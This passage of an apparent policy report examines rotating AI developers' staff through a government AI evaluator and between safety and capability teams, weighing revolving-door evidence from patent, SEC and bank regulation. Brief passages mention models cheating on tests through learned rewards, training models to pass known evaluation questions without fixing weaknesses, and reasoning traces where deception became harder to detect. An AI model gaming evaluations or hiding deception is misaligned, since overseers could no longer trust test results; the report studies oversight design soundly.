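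Credit in promotion reviews is harder to guarantee. Even if a firm announces that six months at CAISI counts as much as six months on a new model, a manager can still write that the candidate has no recent results. Congress checks the armed services by comparing promotion rates, but those comparisons need large groups. If ten people return to a developer in a year, one promotion moves their rate by ten percentage points. The military's practice of including a joint officer on the promotion board would be a better model. A developer could put someone who has worked for a government evaluator on every panel that considers a returning researcher.

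These measures would make a tour much less of a sacrifice for the person who goes, but a rival firm could still offer her the same promotion without one.

### A rule for the whole industry

If every large developer had the same requirement, researchers could no longer avoid it by moving from Google to Anthropic. The qualification would also be valid at every developer, so a researcher who served while at Google could take a senior post at Anthropic without serving again. The return rate in the example would probably rise, because someone who came back to a different developer would still count as returning.

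Google would be reluctant to pay for a researcher's six months of government service if Anthropic could then hire her, fully qualified. Google could ask her to stay for a year afterwards or repay part of the cost. Congress could instead charge every covered firm a share of the total cost, regardless of which firms employed the researchers who took part.

Developers would probably prefer an industry-wide rule to acting alone. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing for its share sale to mean that the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. A company that will not slow down alone is unlikely to send away its best researchers while its rivals keep theirs.

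Leaving for a start-up would be the most obvious way to avoid a rotation requirement. Dean left Google with three well-known colleagues to found Discovery Loop. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, started Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. A new company with little revenue would fall outside the FRONTIER Act's definition of a large developer, so a rule based on that definition would not restrict the titles its founders could hold.

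Few people seem likely to found a company to avoid six months in Washington. Researchers already leave AI firms for much stronger reasons, such as control over their research and a large share of the profits. Some come back. Fortune (2026) described researchers leaving Thinking Machines, a start-up that had raised about $2 billion, with at least one heading to OpenAI. If the rule covered everyone in a senior post, anyone who returned to one would have to meet it. A tolerable compromise would be to exempt small firms until they cross the threshold, and then give their leaders time to serve.

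Chinese developers pose a limited threat to the rule. Fortune noted that they do not compete with the leading American companies for the same pool of researchers, so an ambitious OpenAI manager is unlikely to move to DeepSeek to escape a tour. Chinese developers would keep all their staff while American firms lent some of theirs out, but the 33 people lent would be less than 0.2% of the researchers and engineers in Zeki's data. The loss would be greater if those 33 were among the best.

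Such a rule would be harder to apply in Europe, where DeepMind has its headquarters in London. According to Nolan, DeepMind made 49% of the hires for advanced AI roles in Europe, Africa and the Middle East in 2022–23, but only 18.6% three years later. Anthropic and Mistral, a French developer, gained most from the decline. If an American law required DeepMind's London managers to work in Washington before they could be promoted, Mistral could try to recruit them by offering promotion without the move.

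Congress could let service at Britain's AI Security Institute count instead. The institute is much larger than CAISSI, so it could take visiting staff more easily, and a manager in London would not have to move. The two governments would first have to trust each other's testers, but in September 2026 the White House was asking developers not to give British testers access to their new models.

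## Does moving staff between overseer and overseen weaken oversight?

Unlike the armed services, a government evaluator has to judge the organisations it would exchange staff with, so close ties could compromise its judgment. Military experience can't show how likely that is. Economists have studied the problem mainly in patents, banking and company accounts, where people often move between a regulator and the firms it deals with.

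### Two predictions about the next job

A CAISSI tester who hopes to work for OpenAI one day may go easy on its models to avoid annoying a future employer. Economists call this rent-seeking, and it is one route to capture. She may instead search for flaws as hard as she can, because a developer will pay more for someone who has proved she can find them. This is the human-capital or skill-signalling hypothesis.

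Whether the prospect of an industry job makes regulators tougher or friendlier to firms depends on why firms hire them. A firm that wants expertise will value a tough record, while one that wants influence inside the agency will value a friendly one. Regulators might also favour complicated rules, since their knowledge of those rules would then be worth more outside government.

A visitor on loan from a developer has both a past and a future employer to consider, normally the same company.

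### Patent examiners and the firms that hired them

The most detailed evidence comes from the US patent office, which assigns applications almost at random among the examiners in a narrow technical field. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked just over a million decisions from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who made them, and identified which examiners later left, usually for much better pay, to join law firms that file patents for inventors.

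Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. This raised an application's chance of success by 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. About 63% of all applications succeeded. The lower estimate adjusts for each examiner's overall generosity and each firm's overall success rate.

An examiner might simply have admired a firm's work, and therefore approved its applications and wanted to join it. Several further results make this explanation unlikely:

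- Examiners were also more generous, by 6.2% to 11%, to other firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer. That fits someone who wants to live in Chicago but does not know which firm there will have a vacancy.
- They favoured firms near the universities they had attended. Examiners who stayed at the patent office did not.
- The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners.
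- Later patents cited the favoured patents 21% to 27% less often, a sign that weaker applications were getting through.

Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that the figures could arise without anyone making a deal. A habit of not upsetting people you may one day work with would produce the same result.

### SEC lawyers and bank regulators

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. The lawyers worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007, and about 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. In cases that produced damages, those who later joined private firms had won larger sums than their colleagues.

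SEC lawyers who later joined firms with a lot of experience defending clients against the SEC had been the toughest. Damages were 28% higher in the cases of lawyers who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for this experience than in those of lawyers who joined a firm at the median. The SEC was also somewhat more likely to have charged the chief executive personally. Lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff showed some signs of leniency. The study could not cover cases the SEC decided not to bring, where a favour would be easiest to hide.

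The evidence on bank regulators also goes against a simple exchange of leniency for jobs. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was strict. If they were earning private jobs by being lenient, fewer should have left at those times. But Lucca and colleagues warn that such broad figures cannot rule out favours to particular banks.

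*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares state and federal bank examiners using a rule under which their agencies take turns examining the same bank, usually every 12 or 18 months. The agencies rotated, but staff did not move between them. Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades in banks' safety ratings, and state examiners made 55% of the upgrades.

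State examiners were no more lenient, and if anything were stricter, in states where many of them went on to jobs in finance. They were more lenient where the state spent less on training them and, above all, where the local economy was weak. A one-standard-deviation rise in unemployment widened the gap between state and federal ratings by about half.

Restrictions on changing jobs would not prevent that kind of leniency. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists largely to help American business, so it could go easy on developers even if none of its staff had ever worked for one or wanted to.

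The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they make different comparisons. Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how a patent examiner treated a future employer with how the same examiner treated everyone else. The SEC study mostly compared lawyers with one another, and the banking studies compared states and periods. A lawyer could be tough in general and still spare one firm, and only a comparison like Tabakovic and Wollmann's would reliably reveal that.

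More people also see an SEC lawyer's work than a patent examiner's. An SEC lawyer's victories appear in court records, where law firms looking to hire can find them. A patent examiner's supervisor has to approve each decision, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the approval as mostly a "rubber stamp".

CAISI's testers are now more like the patent examiners. So little of the government's testing is public that a tester who finds a serious flaw may be unable to show the work to any potential employer except the developer whose release she delayed. Publishing more would give testers a stronger career incentive to be tough.

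### Reviewers who came from industry

A promotion rule would mainly send people from firms into government. There is less evidence about moves in that direction, but it is more worrying. *Conflicted Regulators* (Kubic, Toynbee and Silva, 2024) studies accountants who review companies' financial statements for the SEC, some of whom had previously worked for the accounting firm that audited the company under review.

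McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* reports on a study of 14 years of employment records for more than 250 SEC reviewers. Teams that included someone with a tie to the company's auditor flagged errors 16% to 19% of the time, depending on team size, compared with 32% for teams without one. Reviewers with ties also asked fewer questions and pressed less often for corrections. The SEC did not assign reviewers at random, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the companies.

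These reviewers had no financial stake in the outcome and had worked for the company's auditor, never for the company. Toynbee suspects the bias was unconscious. It was strongest in a reviewer's first three to five years at the SEC and then began to fade.

The SEC seems to have recognised the problem, but only briefly. Reviewers' chance of working on the review of a company that their old firm audited was 3% in their first year and 25% in their second.

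The evidence on lawyers is more reassuring. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference in results between SEC lawyers who had come from private firms and the rest, although they had only 195 lawyer-case pairs. A lawyer who has already filed charges against a company may also find it harder to overlook a problem than an accountant deciding whether to ask another question. Testing a model is closer to the accountant's work, because the result depends heavily on whether the tester tries one more way to break the safeguards.

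A developer's employee on a six-month tour at CAISI would spend the whole tour in the period when the SEC reviewers' bias was strongest. Her tie would also be more direct than theirs, because she would be returning to the developer. Adding permanent staff to her team might not be enough protection, because the low SEC figures cover whole teams, including reviewers without ties.

In *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, Toynbee also gives an example that is uncomfortable for supporters of a promotion rule. She cites a 2021 *New York Times* report about tax lawyers who left large accounting firms for the Treasury, drafted rules that benefited their clients, and then returned to their old firms with promotions.

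A promotion rule would make that sequence a normal career path. If every tour counted equally toward promotion, harsh testers would qualify just as lenient ones do, which would remove some of the temptation to be lenient. But the developer would still choose which of its qualified people got the best job.

### Inspection plans and test questions

People who leave a regulator also take information with them. The SEC writes to companies when it has doubts about their filings. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (2023) reports that companies using former SEC lawyers to answer these letters had about 32% lower odds of having to amend the filing than companies using other lawyers. The difference came from lawyers who had recently left the SEC, probably because they still knew people there.

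The worst case involved KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors. According to POGO's *How Accountants Took Washington’s Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme*, Brian Sweet left the board for KPMG with confidential documents. On his fourth day he told his new boss that he knew which audits the board planned to inspect that year, and that evening his boss asked for the list. KPMG partners later used inside information to cheat on inspections.

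A visitor returning from CAISSI to Google could do similar damage without carrying any documents. If she remembered how the centre tests whether a model will help make a nerve agent, her colleagues could train the next model to refuse those particular requests without fixing the underlying weakness. CAISSI could limit this by showing visitors only the tests they work on and replacing those tests after they leave, but that would be expensive because experts have to write the new ones.

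Some of what people take back is useful. George Mason University's *Do former regulators improve the quality of audits?* (2024) describes research suggesting that former regulators may improve audits at the firms they join. It recommends exchanges with strong safeguards rather than attempts to stop people moving, and suggests the SEC's accounting fellowship as a model.

### The accounting fellows and the Takeover Panel

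The SEC founded that fellowship in 1972, and it is probably the closest American precedent for lending developers' staff to an evaluator. Four fellows who began two-year terms in April 2003 came from Deloitte, Ernst & Young and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), according to the Journal of Accountancy (2003). Fellows have the same responsibilities as the permanent staff they join, including helping to write rules and advising on difficult accounting questions.

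The SEC's *Professional Accounting Fellowship Program* (2022) requires fellows to end every employment relationship before they start, whereas Hannah Weiss would have stayed on Anthropic's payroll. Fellows must also stay out of all matters related to their former employer. *Who Benefits from a Revolving Door Between the SEC and Public Accounting*, from NACD, an association of company directors, describes some wider checks. The SEC discloses its staff's meetings with outsiders and publishes their comments on proposed rules. The commissioners also take advice from economists and visiting academics who are independent of the accounting firms.

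Resigning removes less of a fellow's conflict of interest if she expects her old firm to rehire her. Wesley Bricker moved four times between PwC and the SEC, according to the Revolving Door Project's *SEC Chief Accountant's Trip(s) through the Revolving Door* (2019). He became the SEC's chief accountant and then, in 2019, a vice chair at PwC.

Nobody seems to have compared the fellows' advice with that of permanent staff, so the scheme has produced little evidence about bias in more than 50 years. Regulators evidently find it useful, though. In March 2026 the PCAOB (2026) announced its own two-year fellowship for practising auditors, despite its experience with KPMG.

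Britain's Takeover Panel relies on secondees even more heavily. It has enforced the rules for company takeovers since 1968, and its staff combines permanent employees with secondees from law firms, accounting firms and investment banks. Even its director general has usually been an investment banker on secondment. A company that dislikes a ruling can take it to a separate hearings committee and then to an appeal board. Anyone who discloses the panel's confidential information without authority can be prosecuted. Companies rarely challenge the panel in court, which suggests they mostly accept its decisions, but their acceptance is weak evidence that secondees are impartial.

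The panel also has two advantages that CAISSI lacks. A bank that advises the bidder in one takeover may advise the target in the next, so it gains little in the long run from rules that favour bidders. Each takeover also tends to have an opponent who will complain at once about a biased ruling. In AI testing, the developer is always the company under test, and when a tester is too lenient, the people at risk don't know that a test took place.

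### Time limits for resident inspectors

Some regulators station staff inside the organisations they oversee but rotate them to prevent the closeness that joint duty was meant to create. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every operating American nuclear power plant and normally moves them within seven years. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, generally changes the examiner in charge of a large bank about every five years.

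Congress wanted the intelligence agencies' joint-duty rule to familiarize officers with one another's agencies. The 2004 law behind that rule also imposed a cooling-off period on senior bank examiners, to keep them from becoming too familiar with banks. For a year after leaving the government, these examiners may not work for a bank they were recently responsible for examining.

Staff may grow close to the people they oversee long before a time limit takes effect. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review how it supervised banks. One employee told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks on the job. That is one person's impression, but it suggests that a limit measured in years cannot prevent capture on its own.

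Moving inspectors also has a drawback, since a newcomer must learn the plant or bank from the beginning. A five- or seven-year posting would be far too long at an AI developer. Anthropic is only about five years old, and a tester's knowledge of one model soon goes out of date. A government tester based at a developer could probably move every year without losing much. If she rotated among six developers, she would not return to the first until five years after leaving it.

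### Safeguards with only six developers

Most of these studies support the simplest safeguard, which is to keep visiting staff away from their own employer's models. The SEC can easily apply a similar rule to its fellows from accounting firms. Six firms audit most large American companies, but the SEC oversees thousands of companies, so a fellow whose old firm audits a quarter of them can still work on the rest.

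CAISSI has far fewer companies to divide among its staff. Suppose it hosts 30 visitors, five from each of the six frontier developers in the White House accord. If visitors do not test their own firm's models, 25 are available for each test. If half of the visitors come from one developer, only 15 can test that developer's models. A limit on each firm's share of visitors would prevent this and keep one company's way of thinking from dominating the centre.

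Visitors who are barred only from testing their own firm's models can still test its rivals' models. The studies looked mainly for leniency, but a DeepMind researcher testing an OpenAI model might be tempted to be too harsh. Conflict-of-interest law may require her to skip that test too. If every visitor had to avoid testing models from both her own firm and its competitors, none of the 30 could test any frontier model.

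She might also be too lenient towards a rival she hopes to join. Patent examiners favoured prospective employers as well as actual ones, and researchers often move between developers. There are so few developers that nearly every firm she could test might also hire her.

The safest arrangement is for visitors to design tests and explain how developers train models, while permanent staff run the tests and interpret the results. The permanent staff would need enough skill to reject a visitor's advice, which is difficult for a centre that has been losing people. Even then, a visitor could design a test to avoid her own firm's weak points, so someone from outside that firm should check the design.

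Cooling-off periods need different terms for visitors and permanent staff. Barring visitors from returning to their original employer would defeat the purpose of rotation, but CAISSI could bar a DeepMind visitor who had helped test Anthropic's models from joining Anthropic for a year. Permanent staff could face a ban like the one for bank examiners, covering any developer whose models they had recently tested. Emery and Faccio's *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* found that companies were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a regulator who had left within the previous two years, so a one-year ban might be too short.

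Long bans would also make recruitment harder. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that restricting examiners' later jobs could deter talented people from joining the patent office. Bank regulators already have trouble keeping staff. Lucca and colleagues found that 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. A CAISSI tester who had worked on all six developers' models could be barred from joining any of them for a year, so the government might have to pay her for that year.

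The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a neutral federal body assign accredited private auditors to developers. This would stop developers from picking friendly auditors, but an auditor could still favour a developer she hoped to join. Patent examiners favoured firms they hoped to join even though the patent office assigned them applications almost at random.

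Bias in AI testing would also be hard to detect afterwards. A common rule of thumb gives the number of tests a researcher would need in each group, with and without a conflicted tester, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference:

*n* ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the average share of tests that find a problem and *d* is the gap between the groups. With rates like those in the SEC reviews, 32% and about 17%, *p* is 0.245, *d* is 0.15 and *n* is about 130, so the researcher would need about 260 tests in all. If six developers each submitted six models a year, that would take more than seven years, and the developers would have replaced every model in the early tests long before then.

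CAISI could find out sooner whether moving staff weakens its oversight by having a second team repeat some tests without seeing the first team's results. Britain's AI Security Institute could be that second team if both governments agreed. The two institutes should test the same models rather than take turns, because Agarwal and colleagues found that banks received more lenient ratings after alternating examinations replaced joint ones.

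## Would rotation bring safety and capability teams closer together?

The distance between safety and capability teams varies by developer and keeps changing. OpenAI has left the fullest public record because it has often reorganised its safety staff.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than humans. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke the team up. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to "shiny products". Fortune later reported that the team never received its promised share. Having a separate name and a promised budget gave the team little protection because other people controlled its access to computing power.

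Since then OpenAI has moved its safety staff closer to its other researchers. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, cites a Wired report that chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a July 2026 memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. It was the second such merger in less than two years.

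OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the newspaper reported that OpenAI shut the team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among existing teams. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that the leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both versions, the specialists work under separate leads. Constantin worried that no single team now saw all these risks together, though Jain presumably can.

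Three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* after OpenAI dismissed them in the autumn of 2026. It offers some evidence about whether the company listened to its safety staff, which an organisation chart can't show. They describe a company where they could raise concerns and disagree openly, and one of them had worked with board members and top executives on an agreement between companies. They had an interest in defending the way they had worked, but one might expect people with a grievance to complain that nobody had listened to them.

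The letter also gives an example of safety work that starts late. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff can read it for signs of deception. Korbak investigated why such signs had become harder to check for in OpenAI's Astra models. If a training choice was the cause, the best time to object was before the capability team made it. Korbak and colleagues do not say whether a safety researcher was there to object.

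### Who can delay a release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence on a model's risks and advises senior management, which decides whether to release the model. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that a committee of its board could also delay a release.

Anthropic combined safety and capability work at the executive level in October 2024, when it made Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, responsible for applying its safety policy. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety rules, the response plan for a model that reached a danger threshold went to internal councils for approval. None of these arrangements gave an ordinary safety researcher a veto. The three companies don't appear to publish how they divide computing power between safety and capability work, so outsiders can't tell whether safety teams still struggle to get enough of it.

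Keeping the teams somewhat apart can protect safety testing from launch pressure. Suppose a tester finds a weakness ten days before a launch and needs three weeks to investigate it. If her manager is also responsible for the launch date, he may persuade her to investigate less before anyone more senior hears of the problem. A manager with no stake in the date has less reason to do that. But a manager responsible for both could have given her access two months earlier, when three weeks of work would not have delayed the launch. OpenAI's current structure makes the early start easier, but it also makes the company rely more on people outside Glaese's part of it who can still say no to a launch.

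### Sending only the safety staff to government

The Joint Staff brought Army and Navy officers together because both services had to send people. Postings to CAISI would bring a developer's safety and capability teams together only if capability researchers went too. If the developer could choose whom to send, it would probably send safety researchers, because testing is close to their normal work, more of them would volunteer, and their absence is less likely to delay the next model.

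Some people have already followed this path. Jasmine Wang, who signed the letter, was an intern at OpenAI in 2019, later led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute and returned to OpenAI in 2025. There she helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Mikita Balesni helped found Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, before moving to OpenAI to work on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). Both brought their experience as evaluators to the safety side of the company.

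A safety researcher who spends six months at CAISSI would learn how sceptical outsiders attack a safety case and what evidence would satisfy them. She would come back with better tests and a contact in government, which would help her own team most. The capability team would mainly notice that she made more requests, though perhaps better justified ones. It might start to see her as the government's representative, in which case the posting would have widened the gap between the teams.

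### Sending both

Suppose the developer also sends the researcher who designs its reinforcement learning rewards. She spends her first weeks at CAISI trying to catch a model that cheats on its tests, and realises that a reward much like one of her own could have taught it to cheat.

Her safety colleague in the same office also learns from her when a capability team finalizes its rewards, how a week's delay affects its work, and which requests are easy to meet if they come early enough. When the two return to their company, she can put a safety review into the plan for her next training run, and he knows whom to call when he sees a problem. The conflict-of-interest rules would probably have kept both of them away from their own company's models, so they would have learned all this from other companies' models.

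Rotation would give few capability researchers experience of government testing. In the earlier example of 33 six-month postings, about 67 people a year would start a tour, or roughly 11 from each of six developers. If half came from capability teams, that would be five or six people per developer each year. That might be enough to bring the teams closer if they included a future head of research, but it would achieve very little if developers sent people their teams could easily spare.

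This is a reason to prefer a promotion rule to voluntary exchange. If the rule covers everyone who can authorise a large training run, most of the people who rotate will come from capability teams, because those teams run the training. A voluntary scheme would need a separate condition, such as requiring at least half of each developer's visitors to come from capability teams.

### When a group listens to a newcomer

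A returning researcher still has to persuade colleagues who never left. In the best-known experiment on this problem, reported in *Knowledge transfer between groups via personnel rotation* (Kane, Argote and Levine, 2005), groups of three students folded paper sailboats on a small production line. Each group learned and practised a routine. One member then moved to another group, bringing the routine she had learned.

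Kane and colleagues led some pairs of groups to think of themselves as parts of one larger team, and left others feeling separate. They also varied whether the newcomer's routine was better or worse than her new group's.

Groups that felt they belonged to the same larger team as the newcomer were much more likely to adopt her routine if it was better than theirs. Groups that felt separate mostly kept their own routine, even when hers would have helped them. A shared identity seems to have made the groups pay enough attention to judge whether the newcomer was right, whereas psychologists had tended to assume that people who share an identity accept each other's opinions blindly.

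*Unlocking Knowledge Transfer Potential* (Kane, 2010), a follow-up, is even more relevant to AI safety. It varied how easily a group could see the merits of the newcomer's routine, and found that shared identity mattered most when those merits were hard to see.

The merits of capability work are usually easy to see. A researcher who proposes a new mix of training data can test it overnight and show that the model now writes better code. But a safety researcher may warn that a certain reward will teach the model to hide its mistakes. If her colleagues avoid that reward, they can't easily tell whether she was right.

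Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training. Capability teams adopted it quickly because it made chatbots obviously more useful. They need more trust to accept advice that only prevents harm, so their response depends more on whether they see the adviser as one of their own.

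Rotation within a company seems more likely to bring teams closer than rotation through a government evaluator such as CAISI. Two Anthropic teams share an employer, a chief executive and a stake in the company's success. A researcher returning from CAISI shares these too, but she may also bring back the government's priorities, and her old team may be a little less open with her.

People can identify with the whole organisation and still identify with their own group. *The Effects of Multi-Level Group Identification on Intergroup Cooperation and Performance* (Brown, Sprinkle and Way, 2018) reports another experiment, in which people cooperated more with other groups when they identified strongly with the whole organisation, and also when they identified strongly with their own group within it. The two reinforced each other. So a developer may not have to dissolve its safety team to get the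 team's members to cooperate with everyone else.

Both lines of research have an important limit. The people folding paper boats all shared the goal of making more boats. A safety team and a capability team may agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether to delay it, and a more efficient routine doesn't resolve that disagreement. Rotation is more likely to correct mistakes about what the other team knows than to resolve a real conflict over how much risk to take.

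### Engineers in Japan and on oil wells

Large Japanese manufacturers have moved engineers between research, production and sales for decades. According to Murakami's *Promotion of R&D Professionals in Japan*, these transfers spread knowledge, help departments coordinate, train people and match them to suitable jobs. In *Interfunctional Transfers of Engineers in Japan* (1998), Kusunoki and Numagami used personnel data from one large company to trace when and how often engineers moved, and between which functions. They suggested that the moves may give Japanese companies an unusual ability to combine different kinds of expertise.

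That is a reasonable interpretation, but records of who moved do not show that the products improved. Aoshima (2008), in *Mobility of R&D Workers and Technological Performance*, noted that very little research had tested the popular belief that moving engineers promotes innovation. Aoshima surveyed 718 Japanese semiconductor engineers, who had worked in an average of 2.1 departments. Those who had moved at least once had spent about nine years with their employer before the first move.

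Aoshima also worried that an engineer who moves often may never learn any field deeply. The danger is greatest early in a career. No AI developer could wait nine years before moving a researcher, since that is longer than Anthropic has existed, but she could still finish a couple of substantial projects in her own field first. This is a reason to be careful with a very early tour, even though that is when her team can most easily spare her.

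Better evidence on results comes from a large oil company. *The Nuances of Knowledge Transfer*, from the Tuck School of Business, describes a study by Christian Stadler, Constance Helfat and Gianmario Verona, who followed nine years of the company's drilling and its engineers' moves between units around the world. The engineers applied for posts through an internal job market, and some brought experience of innovative drilling technology.

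Those transfers and the technology itself each lowered costs. When a unit was using a technology for the first time, bringing in an engineer who understood it made the combined savings larger than the sum of the two separate effects. The combined savings were smaller than that sum if the unit already knew the technology, because the engineer's knowledge largely duplicated what the unit had.

A developer could apply this by sending safety researchers to teams that lack their skills. A group that has no safety researchers and is testing a new training method would probably learn more from gaining one than a group that already has three. The study measured drilling costs, though, so it doesn't show whether the units trusted each other more afterwards.

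It can also be hard to tell whether exchanges bring organisations together or happen between those that are already close. *Shukko (Employee Transfers) and Tacit Knowledge Exchange in Japanese Supply Networks* reports that secondments between Japanese electronics firms and their suppliers were most common where the companies already had ties such as shareholdings. The researchers thought secondment was an effective way to build a common culture, but noted that Matsushita seemed to coordinate and motivate its suppliers without it. If safety and capability staff at one developer move freely between teams and get on well, their good relations may predate the moves.

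### A promotion rule inside the company

A developer could copy the 1986 law more directly by requiring staff on safety and capability teams to spend, say, six months on the other kind of team before promotion to a senior technical post. A training specialist would work on safety before leading a large training run, and a safety researcher would work on a capability team before leading a safety group.

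Such a rule would avoid most of the obstacles to government service, since nobody would need a security clearance or have to sell shares, and no rival would learn the company's secrets. It would also match Kane's more favourable condition, because both teams already belong to one company.

No frontier developer appears to have adopted a rule of this kind. Google has an internal market that moves software engineers between groups, according to the Tuck School of Business, but it is voluntary. Some senior people have done both safety and capability work without being required to. Dario Amodei led safety research at OpenAI before overseeing the development of GPT-3. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, led the training that turned its raw models into chatbots and took over its alignment research when the Superalignment team ended. He moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment,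 and left about six months later. These careers don't show that experience on both sides makes a leader more cautious, and Amodei went on to run one of the leading AI developers.

The rule would share some of joint duty's weaknesses. A capability researcher could spend her six months on safety writing a report that nobody needed and still earn her qualification. The host team should therefore give visitors important work, such as running a test whose result could delay a release. A company could also grant itself unlimited exceptions, since no defense secretary or Congress would oversee it. If it published the number of exceptions, at least its employees would notice when they became routine.

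The rule could also weaken safety staff's independence, which is a more serious danger. A safety researcher whose next promotion requires six months under the head of training has a reason to stay on good terms with that person. Patent examiners went easier on firms they hoped to join, and this researcher would know exactly whose approval she needed. Letting her choose among several capability teams would help, as would having someone outside all of them assess her work there.

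The people who advise on whether to release a model should probably be exempt from rotation. A developer could keep a permanent group for that job and rotate everyone else. The group's members might know less about the latest training methods, but they could ask colleagues who had just come back from a capability team.

### Measuring the gap

A developer that wanted to know whether rotation was working could start with the timing of safety work. Measure the time from the day a team begins planning a training run to the day training ends, and record when a safety researcher first sees the plan and can comment on it:

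Early involvement = time remaining when safety staff join ÷ total time from first plan to end of training

If planning takes 60 days and training takes 90, a safety researcher who joins on day 130 has 20 of the 150 days left, a score of 13%. One who joins on day 15 scores 90%. A high score would mean little if she couldn't see the rewards or the data, so the developer should also record her access.

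It is harder to measure how often safety staff's objections change a decision. Suppose safety staff raise 40 objections in one year and 10 lead to a change. The next year they raise 12, and nine lead to a change. The rate has risen from 25% to 75%, but there were fewer changes, and the staff may have stopped raising objections they expected to lose. There may also have been fewer objections because capability teams were fixing problems before anyone had to object. Someone from outside both teams would have to read a sample of the plans and judge how many serious problems nobody had raised.

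Personnel records would show who moves between the teams. Suppose safety staff make up 10% of a developer's technical workforce, and 200 capability researchers change teams in a year. If they chose their new teams without regard to the divide, about 20 would move to safety:

Openness = actual moves into safety ÷ (all moves by capability staff × safety's share of technical staff)

If only four moved to safety, openness would be 0.2. The developer should do the same calculation for moves in the other direction, because a company where safety researchers regularly leave for capability work and nobody comes back has a different problem from one where nobody moves. It could also compare the later promotion rates of those who crossed over and those who stayed, as Congress does for joint duty. With a handful of people, it would need several years of records to do this.

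Embedded evaluators could collect much of this. METR has already interviewed Anthropic employees and studied internal staffing figures, so it could ask when safety staff joined the last few training runs. Apollo Research and the other evaluators at OpenAI work under narrower terms and would need OpenAI's agreement to do the same. Interviewees would need to feel safe answering honestly, and the dismissals at OpenAI may have made that harder.

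Good measures alone would not show that rotation caused an improvement, because developers change so much else at the same time. Since a company could not rotate all its managers at once, it could run a fairer test by listing 20 team leaders due for a tour on the other side, choosing ten at random to go first, and comparing the two groups' teams a year later. If safety staff joined the first group's training runs earlier and changed more of their plans, the tours would probably be the cause. With ten leaders in each group, the test could detect only a large difference, and it would have to end when the second ten left on their own tours.
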